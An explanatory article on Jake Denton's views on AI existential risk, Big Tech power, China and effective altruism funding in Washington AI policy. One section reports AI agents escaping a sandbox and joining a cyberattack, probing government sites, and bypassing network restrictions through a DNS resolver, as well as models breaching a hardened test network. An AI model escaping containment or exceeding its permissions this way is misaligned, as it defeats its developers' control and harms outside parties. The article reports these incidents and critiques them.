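# Jake Denton on existential risk, effective altruism and AI regulation

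## Jake Denton and the Washington debate over AI risk

Jake Denton is an American technology policy analyst. He was a research associate at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law, named him its chief technology officer. In articles and interviews in 2023 and 2024, he disagreed with the researchers and executives who warned that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Denton thought the more pressing danger was that a few large companies would control the technology. He also wanted Congress to regulate AI, unlike many conservatives who shared his impatience with talk of extinction.

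### Career

Denton graduated from American University in 2021, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*, a Reuters story by Jody Godoy. By November 2022 he was writing for Heritage's Tech Policy Center, at first about common conservative complaints against Silicon Valley. His Heritage Foundation author page, *Jake Denton*, lists a piece from that month calling for a ban on TikTok. His author page at The Daily Signal, a conservative news site that Heritage founded, is also titled *Jake Denton* and includes an article with Hans von Spakovsky on a Republican lawsuit against Google, which had marked millions of the party's campaign emails as spam. He began writing about AI as well in 2023.

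The last article on Heritage's list is dated June 12, 2024, and Heritage now describes Denton as a former research associate. It is unclear when he left, or whether he held another job before joining the FTC eight months after that article. He announced the appointment on X. He replaced Stephanie Nguyen, who had held the post since 2022, when Lina Khan chaired the agency. The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had complained about the dominance of large technology companies but had also warned regulators against impeding American innovation.

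*FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025), a report by the trade outlet PYMNTS, says Denton worked on Project 2025, the Heritage policy plan widely read as a blueprint for the Trump administration. The Reuters story describes the project without connecting him to it, so the claim may be a misreading. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), updated that December, still includes an Office of Technology, but public sources do not make clear whether Denton remained chief technology officer in late 2026.

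### The dispute he entered in 2023

The argument that AI could end in catastrophe is older than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought it to Washington. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* plainly explains its best-known form. Many technology firms want to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human reasoning in most areas. This might be followed by a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Such a system's goals might differ from the ones its makers intended, a failure that researchers call misalignment. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, so the system would tend to gather resources and remove obstacles, and human beings could count as both.

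In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argued that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On this view, even a system that obeys its user perfectly could help that user kill a great many people. Nielsen thought that many people find a rogue AI implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether.

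In spring 2023, thousands of technology leaders and others signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Gainor (2023), in *The shocking response to AI and what to do now*, an opinion piece for Fox News, described the news coverage as "nothing short of apocalyptic". At the end of May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement urging the world to take extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Two weeks earlier, on May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that the country needed a new agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Wheeler (2023) quoted the testimony as part of a "drum beat" of AI executives asking for regulation. Licensing here means that a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. It would apply mainly to frontier models, the most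 capable general-purpose systems of their time.

People who put existential risk first were the natural supporters of such measures. Many of them had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and a large funder of work on AI risk. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, a post on EA's online forum, argues that an uncontrollable AI could plausibly be the greatest threat to humanity within decades, ahead of climate change and nuclear war. The post cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for that ranking and also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Opponents call people in this camp "doomers", usually with contempt. In Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a critic complained that doomers, many of them from EA and funded by it,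 led almost all the early groups working on AI policy.

Others wanted governments to deal first with the harms AI was already causing, though not all of them dismissed the long-term danger. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch said in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it took long-term risks seriously, but objected that superintelligence received outsized attention while existing models already needed governing. Writers in the magazine Noema thought extinction by a rogue AI was unlikely, though not impossible, and accepted that people might misuse less capable systems to cause mass death.

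A sharper version appeared in the left-wing magazine The Nation, where a critic treated the talk of extinction as marketing. Altman had proposed rules under which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI, and had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned regulation. For this critic, "the real threat" was the industry itself. The critic was alleging regulatory capture, as Denton later would from the right. In regulatory capture, established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

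The third camp put innovation first and feared that Congress would do too much. One 2023 Fox News opinion piece compared writing rules for all AI with chatbots in mind to regulating all uses of metal to prevent car accidents. It called for use-based regulation, which governs what people do with an AI system instead of the model itself, and said agencies should start from each industry's existing laws. Another Fox News contributor accused Democrats of using "extreme hypotheticals" to gain power over AI and proposed three industry guidelines in place of new powers: tell people when an AI made something, apply the same laws as to any other tool, and keep the information that users submit secure. The policy analyst Adam Thierer later went further in testimony to Congress and asked for a federal moratorium on new AI mandates, arguing that conflicting rules would crush small developers.

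By 2025 governments were moving away from the first camp. Brookings observed in *Are AI existential risks real* that the Paris AI summit that year had paid less attention to existential risk than the 2023 and 2024 meetings. It approved of the change because it thought more urgent problems needed the time and money, but it held that safety measures would become necessary as systems approached human intelligence. Denton wrote on the subject earlier, when Washington was still debating proposals for licensing and pauses.

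### His texts and interviews

The record is small. Denton's articles on AI are opinion pieces of a few pages each, and the longest statement of his views is a conversation on a podcast. These are the main items:

- **July 2023.** Denton and Hafera (2023), in *The Tech Trajectory*, followed dependence on screens from the toddler's tablet to the adult's dating app. The article, first published in *The American Mind*, is not about AI and proposes no law.
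- **Summer 2023.** Samuel Mangold-Lenett of The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, interviewed Denton for an episode called Radio America's *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*. The last twenty minutes or so are mostly about AI.
- **October 2023.** Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, opposed working with China on AI rules and called for "appropriate guardrails". Kara Frederick directed the Tech Policy Center, and Fox News published the piece.
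- **March 2024.** Compact's *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab* is Denton's attack on closed AI models and his most direct statement about existential risk.
- **May 2024.** "The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI", in The European Conservative, is a defense of open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify, against the European Union's AI Act.
- **June 2024.** "California's Gift to Big Tech", again in *Compact*, is his case against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.

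Denton also discussed AI's political implications on Fox News's "Fox & Friends First", around the time of a classified briefing for senators. He appeared in another Fox News segment, about Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with technology executives, described in the caption as a "PR stunt". On X he used the name @realjdenton.

All of this predates his time in government, and the FTC's conduct since then does not show what he thinks now. The agency created the role of chief technologist to advise it on emerging technology, but its commissioners decide which companies to investigate or sue. A case against a technology firm is therefore no evidence that Denton recommended it or agreed with it. Articles from 2023 and 2024 also do not show what he thinks of the much stronger models of 2026.

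### The law he wanted

In July 2023 Denton told Fox News that Congress should pass AI legislation, according to a Hawaii Tribune-Herald story that gives no details of the law he had in mind. The interview may be the one about the senators' briefing, but the caption is undated. The podcast is a much better source for what his position is.

His one specific proposal there was a law on AI explainability. An AI system is explainable to the extent that a person can find out why it produced a given result. Denton wanted developers to keep their systems open enough for outsiders to audit how they make decisions, so that the government could keep track of the technology as it grew. He complained that every briefing on Capitol Hill recommended something like this but nobody had written the bill. He did not say who would carry out the audits, which systems the law would cover or what would happen to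 a developer that failed. A company could also open its model completely and still be unable to explain it, because a large language model has billions of numerical parameters and researchers can only partly trace how they produce an answer.

Denton gave more thought to when to regulate AI. He argued that a mistaken rule would do little damage in 2023, because hardly any company had yet built its business around AI, but would do far more once everyone relied on it. He cited social media as a warning, since Congress had left it alone for years and people could no longer imagine living without it by the time lawmakers tried to write rules. He also said that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had to call workers out of retirement to operate its pipeline by hand because the current staff knew only the digital controls. Similarly, he argued, if AI replaced entry-level programmers and the government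 then had to restrict AI, there might be nobody left to do the work.

This is the setting for his remark about science fiction. Mangold-Lenett had asked whether people should fear a "terminator situation", and Denton talked about automated censorship instead. Later he said that lawmakers could not look at the future of AI without jumping to something out of *Blade Runner*. Such scenarios helped people to understand doomsday risks, he allowed, but they were "a huge distraction" for anyone trying to make policy, and Congress preferred to commission studies of eighteen or thirty-six months over writing a rule. So his complaint in 2023 was nearly the reverse of the innovation camp's. The Fox News contributor feared that extreme hypotheticals would frighten Congress into acting, whereas Denton thought that they helped to keep it from acting at all. (He also mocked "doomerism" in the same conversation,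 but he was speaking of people who think nothing can be done about phones and social media.)

He was no deregulator on other issues either. He called antitrust action against the largest technology companies a "no brainer" and rejected the argument that breaking them up would give China the lead. He scolded Republicans in Congress because, by his count, only about thirty-nine of them had supported a bill to raise fees for very large mergers. He also worried about employment, predicting that office workers who lost their jobs to AI would move down into retail and displace cashiers who had nowhere lower to go.

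By May 2024 his tone had changed. In The European Conservative he attacked a "paternalistic" AI safety movement, accused a handful of technology giants of lobbying for licensing, and warned Congress against "burdensome regulations". He had earlier told lawmakers to try regulating AI, but now he emphasized the harm that a badly drafted law could do, especially to open-source developers unsure whether it covered them. He did not explain the shift. It may partly reflect the proposals he was responding to, since an audit requirement and a license are different things, and even in this article he accepted that governments could reasonably demand more transparency from some privately developed models. But the two positions are in tension, because if vague rules drive small developers away, as he said of Europe, then an early mistake does more harm than he had claimed a year before.

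The right remains divided over how much to regulate AI. Thierer's moratorium would have held back new AI rules. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, written for Heritage after Denton had left, Dorsey (2025) opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress replaced them with federal standards. Dorsey's distrust of the large companies resembles Denton's, but Denton is not known to have taken a side on overriding state laws.

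## Why he ranks Big Tech control and China above superintelligence

Denton directly compared corporate power with superintelligence only once, in his March 2024 article for Compact, and he never made the same comparison for China. His main article on China, from October 2023, does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so the claim that he ranked China above them is an inference from his choice of topics. His concerns about Big Tech and China overlap, because he thought American technology companies were too eager to please Beijing.

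### The argument of March 2024

Denton was responding to a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company at the end of February 2024. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission when it turned from a nonprofit into a business. Denton agreed, and thought the charge raised the larger question of whether people would build AI in the open, as they had built Linux and Firefox, or a few firms would build it in secret. OpenAI had started out in the open, he wrote. It then restructured in 2019 to pursue profit, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023.

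Denton next used Google's chatbot Gemini as an example of what a closed model can hide. Soon after its release, users found that it would not produce images of white people. He also cited answers that defended pedophilia and ones that rated Musk worse than Hitler. He argued that without access to the training data, the algorithms and the model's decision-making, nobody outside Google could learn where the bias came from or how the company would fix it. The example supports only part of his case, because people noticed the bias quickly just by using the chatbot. Secrecy hid only the cause. Open weights might not have revealed it either, since a developer can release a model's weights and still keep its training data private.

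Denton then turned to the companies that buy these models, citing 2023 surveys in which a third of organizations said they used generative AI and 56 percent of workers said they used it on the job. He argued that a business that relies on GPT or Gemini also takes on the supplier's judgment of what is acceptable to write, without being able to inspect that judgment. He called the result a "trojan horse" and predicted that a few suppliers would come to influence the values and internal discussions of much of the business world. He named no company where this had happened, and the surveys don't measure how much AI changes the people who use it.

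Denton's evidence for Microsoft's hold on OpenAI was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which Musk's lawyers had quoted: "We are below them, above them, around them." Denton read this as a confession that closed AI is about consolidating power. Nadella was making a narrower point, that Microsoft had the rights, staff, computers and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The remark is good evidence that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but it doesn't show why either company kept its models closed.

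Denton then concluded that "the real existential threat" was unaccountable technology giants, not "the speculative risk of a sentient superintelligence". He used "existential" differently from people who warn of existential risk, who mean extinction or something about as final. He meant a threat to the country's economy, society and foundations. Such a threat is serious, but a country can survive and reverse it.

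The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On May 18, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed Musk's claims after a jury found that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also never decided whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, the question most relevant to Denton's article. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

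Denton made his positive case for openness in *California's Gift to Big Tech*, a June 2024 Heritage Foundation article mainly about SB 1047. After OpenAI released parts of GPT-2, an early language model, outsiders used it to build a patent-claim generator and the text game *AI Dungeon*. He said that Meta's LLaMA models often rivaled closed ones at a fraction of the computing cost. By contrast, he described OpenAI as "effectively a subsidiary" working for Microsoft's gain. That description is much less accurate now, since by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was moving toward its own stock offering. LLaMA is also an awkward example for an argument against Big Tech, because Meta is one of the largest technology companies. Small firms could build on the model, but only a giant had paid to train it. This kind of openness weakens a supplier's control over its customers, because they can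 keep and modify their own copy, but it does much less to help smaller firms afford to make the next model.

### The case against working with China

In 2023, President Biden promised to work with "our competitors" to harness AI for good. Frederick and Denton replied that this would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. They first pointed to surveillance inside China, where a state data system used AI to flag whole categories of people in Xinjiang for detention. The company iFlytek was helping the government identify individual voices in phone calls, and standards for facial recognition sorted people by features such as skin color.

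They argued that China also exports these tools, and counted 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries. In Ecuador, Huawei helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras for the police and intelligence services. Malaysian police wore body cameras from the Chinese startup Yitu. The writers thought that cooperation required a shared view of what the technology was for, and that the two countries lacked one.

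They argued that joint work on AI could strengthen the People's Liberation Army, because Chinese policy directs civilian technology toward military goals. They cited armed drone swarms and uncrewed patrol vessels, and said that by 2021 the army intended to use AI to find weak points in American operating systems and attack them.

They proposed three things instead:

- The United States should assert itself more in the bodies that set international technical standards, where China had been gaining influence.
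- American companies should open-source elements of their AI, so that others could find and fix possible malicious uses. The model for this was OpenAI's release of a smaller version of GPT-2 in 2019.
- Congress should promote explainable AI, which people affected by a system could audit.

The evidence on surveillance is a strong reason not to let Beijing define acceptable uses of AI, but it has less bearing on cooperation over accidents. Two governments that disagree completely about facial recognition can still both want to know that a model has escaped its test environment. Similarly, the military argument counts against building AI together, but one government can warn another about a dangerous failure without transferring the technology. Frederick and Denton did not separate these kinds of cooperation. Their first remedy also involves dealing with China, since Chinese delegates sit in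 the same standards bodies.

Denton had connected China with Big Tech a few months earlier. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Experts Warn US Could End Up On ‘Losing End’*, he said that any Silicon Valley company with a presence in China would try to please its government. His example was Apple, which had a multibillion-dollar deal with China and disabled its AirDrop file-sharing feature during protests in Hong Kong. "You have to assume the same exact requests would be granted for AI development," he said, because China would shut out a company that refused. He was predicting by analogy and did not cite a case in which a company had changed an AI model at Beijing's request. But this expectation explains why he did not treat the large American firms as natural champions against China. In the same article, the scientist Gary Marcus said by contrast that collaboration would be vital until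 people worked out how to control AI.

### Does the danger depend on sentience?

Denton attached "sentient" to superintelligence, and so dismissed the version of the existential risk argument that is easiest to dismiss. A sentient system has experiences, such as pain, but the usual argument requires only a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. A chess program can beat its opponent without wanting anything in the human sense, and the argument extends that observation to a system acting in the world.

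His ranking can be defended better than he defended it. Concentrated power is already visible, and it will matter even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. It also affects how society handles every other AI risk, because the companies hold most of the information and have the most to lose from rules. The companies' warnings about AI may also serve their own interests. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the chief executives' apocalyptic talk "a misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps forestall government oversight. Barrett pointed out that if Anthropic's Dario Amodei believed development should slow down, his own company could slow down first.

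But Barrett thinks the tech giants use fear to delay rules, whereas Denton thought they used it to get rules that would crush their rivals. Both may be right about different companies or years, but neither motive is evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Barrett accepted that governments might eventually need "drastic pull-the-plug options" and saw rules against present harms as preparation for them.

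The argument for putting extinction first is that it is irreversible, so even a fairly small probability of it deserves a great deal of attention. Courts can break up a monopoly, and voters can replace a government that protected it, but nobody can repair a mistake that kills everyone. To answer this argument, Denton needed to argue that the probability was close to zero, or that working to reduce it would achieve nothing. He did neither, and relied on calling the risk "speculative".

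An unaccountable company can also create both dangers. It is more likely to cut corners with a system it cannot control, and if it does control the system, it gains enormous power over everyone else. OpenAI's founders saw the connection. Sam Altman told the jury in Musk's case, AP reported, that they had started the company partly because they did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence. The ranking therefore matters most where the remedies conflict. Independent audits help with both dangers, but publishing the weights of a very capable model spreads power more widely while making it impossible to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

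### The evidence of 2026

When Denton wrote, examples of an AI system escaping its developer's control came mostly from thought experiments and small tests. But in July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a sandbox, the sealed environment where the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks. In August it announced tighter security and wrote of the "growing risks" of increasingly capable systems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

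The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, an agent working on a search task without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Around the same time, the company was reviewing incidents from the summer on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes these incidents. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information.

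On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier networks contained a weakness for the model to find. This one had no planted weakness and followed many of the usual recommendations for defense. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

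| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI says a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results do not describe the versions the public uses, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

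The chairman of the FTC, Denton's later employer, also warned in September that the human operators of a "rogue" AI would be accountable for what it did, according to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. In October, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. The agency also sought records on privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI as part of a consumer protection investigation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law, and nothing public connects Denton with the decision to issue them.

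This evidence undermines the use of "speculative" for severe risk in general. Systems that nobody claims are sentient have gone around restrictions and attacked outside companies, and some can now break into a hardened network for less than the price of a plane ticket. The evidence doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, or how likely that is. The agent in the September 20 incident went around a barrier to get help with a search task, and no one has reported that it was trying to seize power. OpenAI stopped its agents each time. Breaking into a company network is also far short of defeating every human attempt to regain control.

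Denton's defenders could fairly reply that these events also support his view. They happened inside a large, closed company, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the company's own reports. The FTC chairman's warning also fits Denton's view that the firms must be held accountable. But the harm came from a loss of control, which Denton had set aside to talk about corporate power.

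### Open models and China

Frederick and Denton hoped that open American models would help establish the American version of AI before China could "standardize its own offerings". By late 2026 China had taken up the strategy Denton recommended to the United States, releasing open models, and the best open-weight models were Chinese, though they were some months behind the leading closed American ones.

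His supporters can read this as proof that he was right. Programmers in Brazil or Kenya who want a model they can run and modify will use the best one available. If that model is Chinese rather than American, they may be building on technology made under rules that require generative AI to "uphold the core socialist values". Open models also let thousands of outsiders look for flaws that a company's staff have missed or would prefer not to discuss.

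But the Chinese army can download an American open model as easily as a startup in Ohio can. The 2023 article warned that working with China could strengthen that army, and said the army wanted AI to find weaknesses in American systems. An open model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra would give it a tool to do that. Finding flaws after release would be of limited help, because the developer could not correct copies that others had already downloaded, and a hostile user could try to remove the safeguards.

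The answer probably depends on the model. Frederick and Denton asked companies to open "elements" of their technology and "certain" models, and their example was the smaller version of GPT-2. That modest proposal holds up well, because inspection and wide use have large benefits and a weak model is of little use to an army. In his 2024 articles, Denton defended open source much more broadly and didn't say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. The evidence from Zero Energy makes that omission more serious now than when he wrote.

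### Talks with Beijing

The Trump administration has since moved some way toward the cooperation that Denton opposed under Biden. Condon reported that in September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

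These talks are narrower than what Frederick and Denton feared, because the two countries can exchange warnings without sharing a vision of how to use AI or letting China write American rules. There is still some reason for their suspicion. Neither side has said how it would check the other's conduct, and a government that hides its surveillance programs may also hide its accidents. Denton has made no public comment showing whether he considers the talks the mistake he warned about.

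Trump did not treat the agreement as a reason to slow down, and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. Companies and their allies often use that rivalry to argue for fewer rules at home, but in this case Heritage disagreed. In December 2025 Dorsey argued that China can order its citizens to use AI, while the United States has to persuade its own, so Americans must be able to trust the technology. She cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. In another survey, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurances such as adequate regulation were in place.

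Those surveys measure stated opinions, and many Americans use products they say they don't trust. Dorsey's examples were also chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for children, not models that escape from a laboratory. Still, her conclusion is close to Denton's in 2023, when he and Frederick presented guardrails as part of competing with China, not as a concession to it.

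## Effective altruism money and advocacy in AI policy

Denton's only known comment on nonprofits in AI policy is one sentence in his June 2024 article on SB 1047, which the Heritage Foundation republished. He accepted that some of the more than 400 AI bills then before state legislatures were good-faith efforts, but he saw "the hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many of them. He said that the industry giants had proxies, from trade associations to "freshly-minted, lavishly funded nonprofits". He did not name these nonprofits, and none of his known articles or interviews mentions effective altruism, its donors or the fellowships they paid for.

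Other critics did name EA. They were objecting to grants and job placements that mostly came from one couple's fortune.

### The grants and the fellowships

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the online profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

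Some of the money funded policy fellowships. Open Philanthropy announced a first class of 15 technology policy fellows, who would work on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, then took over the program. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of such temporary staff.

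*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which Politico published in October 2023, made the program notorious. It found Horizon fellows in the offices of all three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to help him with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI.

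The largest grants went to institutions. Most of these figures come from Bordelon. The later Horizon figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That money came from Good Ventures, another nonprofit the couple run.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | 2017 |
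| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | by 2019, then 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| Horizon | $2.9 million, then $11.8 million | 2022, then 2023 |
| RAND Corporation, for AI risk and biosecurity | $5.5 million and $10 million | April and May 2023 |

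RAND, a think tank that has long done government work, is an example of how grants and policy could overlap. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the network members to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said that the document was not yet final and that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing the think tank's analysis. By the end of the year RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, according to a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

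More recent totals are much larger, but they measure different things. Fortune (2025) cited the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, of whom Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in Compact in 2026 that six EA-aligned grantmakers had given away $1.25 billion in 2025. He did not break the sum down by cause, and EA donors also fund mosquito nets and animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the network's total spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. None of these totals shows how much the donors spend on influencing AI policy in Washington, which is the figure relevant to the dispute.

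### A front for industry, or a sincere mistake

Critics often merge two accusations. One is that EA groups are a front for AI companies that want rules to keep out competitors. The other is that the groups are sincere about extinction risk but have the wrong priorities. These accusations lead to different predictions. If the groups are a front, they should change their position when the companies' interests change, but if they are sincere, they should be willing to hurt the companies.

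In his sentence about proxies, Denton alleged a front, but he did not accuse EA. Three weeks later, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made that accusation against EA money. In a letter of July 1, 2024, he asked the FTC to list everyone working there under arrangements like Horizon's (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Denton joined the agency seven months later. Cruz cited a report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside to suppress competition.

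That conclusion goes beyond his evidence. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but Cruz did not show that Moskovitz was acting for Facebook or any other company. Facebook's parent, Meta, publishes open models, and *DC vs. Silicon Valley* lists restrictions on open models among the policies EA groups were promoting. Those restrictions would have worked against Meta's interests.

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, focused on the accusation of mistaken priorities. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* (2025), he wrote that the movement was grounded in fear of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and argued that its rules would delay American firms while China pressed ahead. He also drew on the other accusation when he said that Blumenthal's licensing plan would have given "the Sam Altmans of the world a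 cartel". He attributed the plan to the EA-funded fellow in Blumenthal's office but offered no evidence. Blumenthal's spokesperson had told Politico that the senator made his own decisions, and would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan. The plan also had a Republican co-author, Senator Josh Hawley.

Erwin's title is hard to reconcile with what EA groups have supported. Many effective altruists want export controls that deny China the most advanced chips, which people who want China to win would hardly campaign for. The Washington Examiner found two Horizon fellows whose official profiles mentioned work on such controls. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused EA think tanks of pushing the Biden administration into an AI arms race. Erwin might still object to a movement that could slow both American and Chinese companies.

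Thibeau objected to the philosophy itself, arguing that effective altruists give every person everywhere, including those not yet born, an equal moral claim, and so would dissolve America "in the name of humanity". He wanted Congress to require disclosure from the grantmaking networks behind AI labs and to favor open-weight models in government purchases. Denton would probably like the proposal on open-weight models, but nothing links him to the philosophical argument.

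A milder criticism comes from civil society. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* agrees with effective altruists that evidence should guide good works, but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried in 2023 that the focus on extinction would divert Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also doubted a study suggesting that language models could help people make biological weapons, saying anyone could find the same material on Google.

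Money can shift researchers' priorities even when everyone is sincere. The biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell said that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before the first grant in 2016. Connell's is one person's account, but the influence she describes is more plausible than a conspiracy, because researchers everywhere learn what their funders like.

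### Disclosure, independence and the argument itself

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. The placements support part of his account. By late 2025 Horizon had put fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. The Heritage Foundation, Denton's former employer, had recruited Horizon fellows.

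According to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though they did not need to hold any particular worldview. That language later disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. That is a reasonable demand whatever one thinks of AI risk, and it should apply equally to fellows with other sponsors.

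But a funding source does not refute an argument. The same reasoning would let readers dismiss Denton's articles because of Heritage's donors. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that critics had also called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. He accepted that experts disagreed about AI and asked critics to weigh the arguments. The comparison with COVID proves little about AI, since some speculative worries never come true. The loss of control over OpenAI's agents in 2026 is a stronger reply, because it makes it harder to call the whole field science fiction, as one of Politico's sources did in 2023.

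### Whose side the groups took

Among AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to EA donors. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, one of its four board members, was also Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance, and Matheny joined the trust that helps govern the company. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz said that he would put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

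If the groups were simply fronts, these ties should predict their positions. Often they don't:

- **Licensing, 2023.** Altman and researchers at RAND both favored it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". The company with the closest ties to EA money was thus on the other side.
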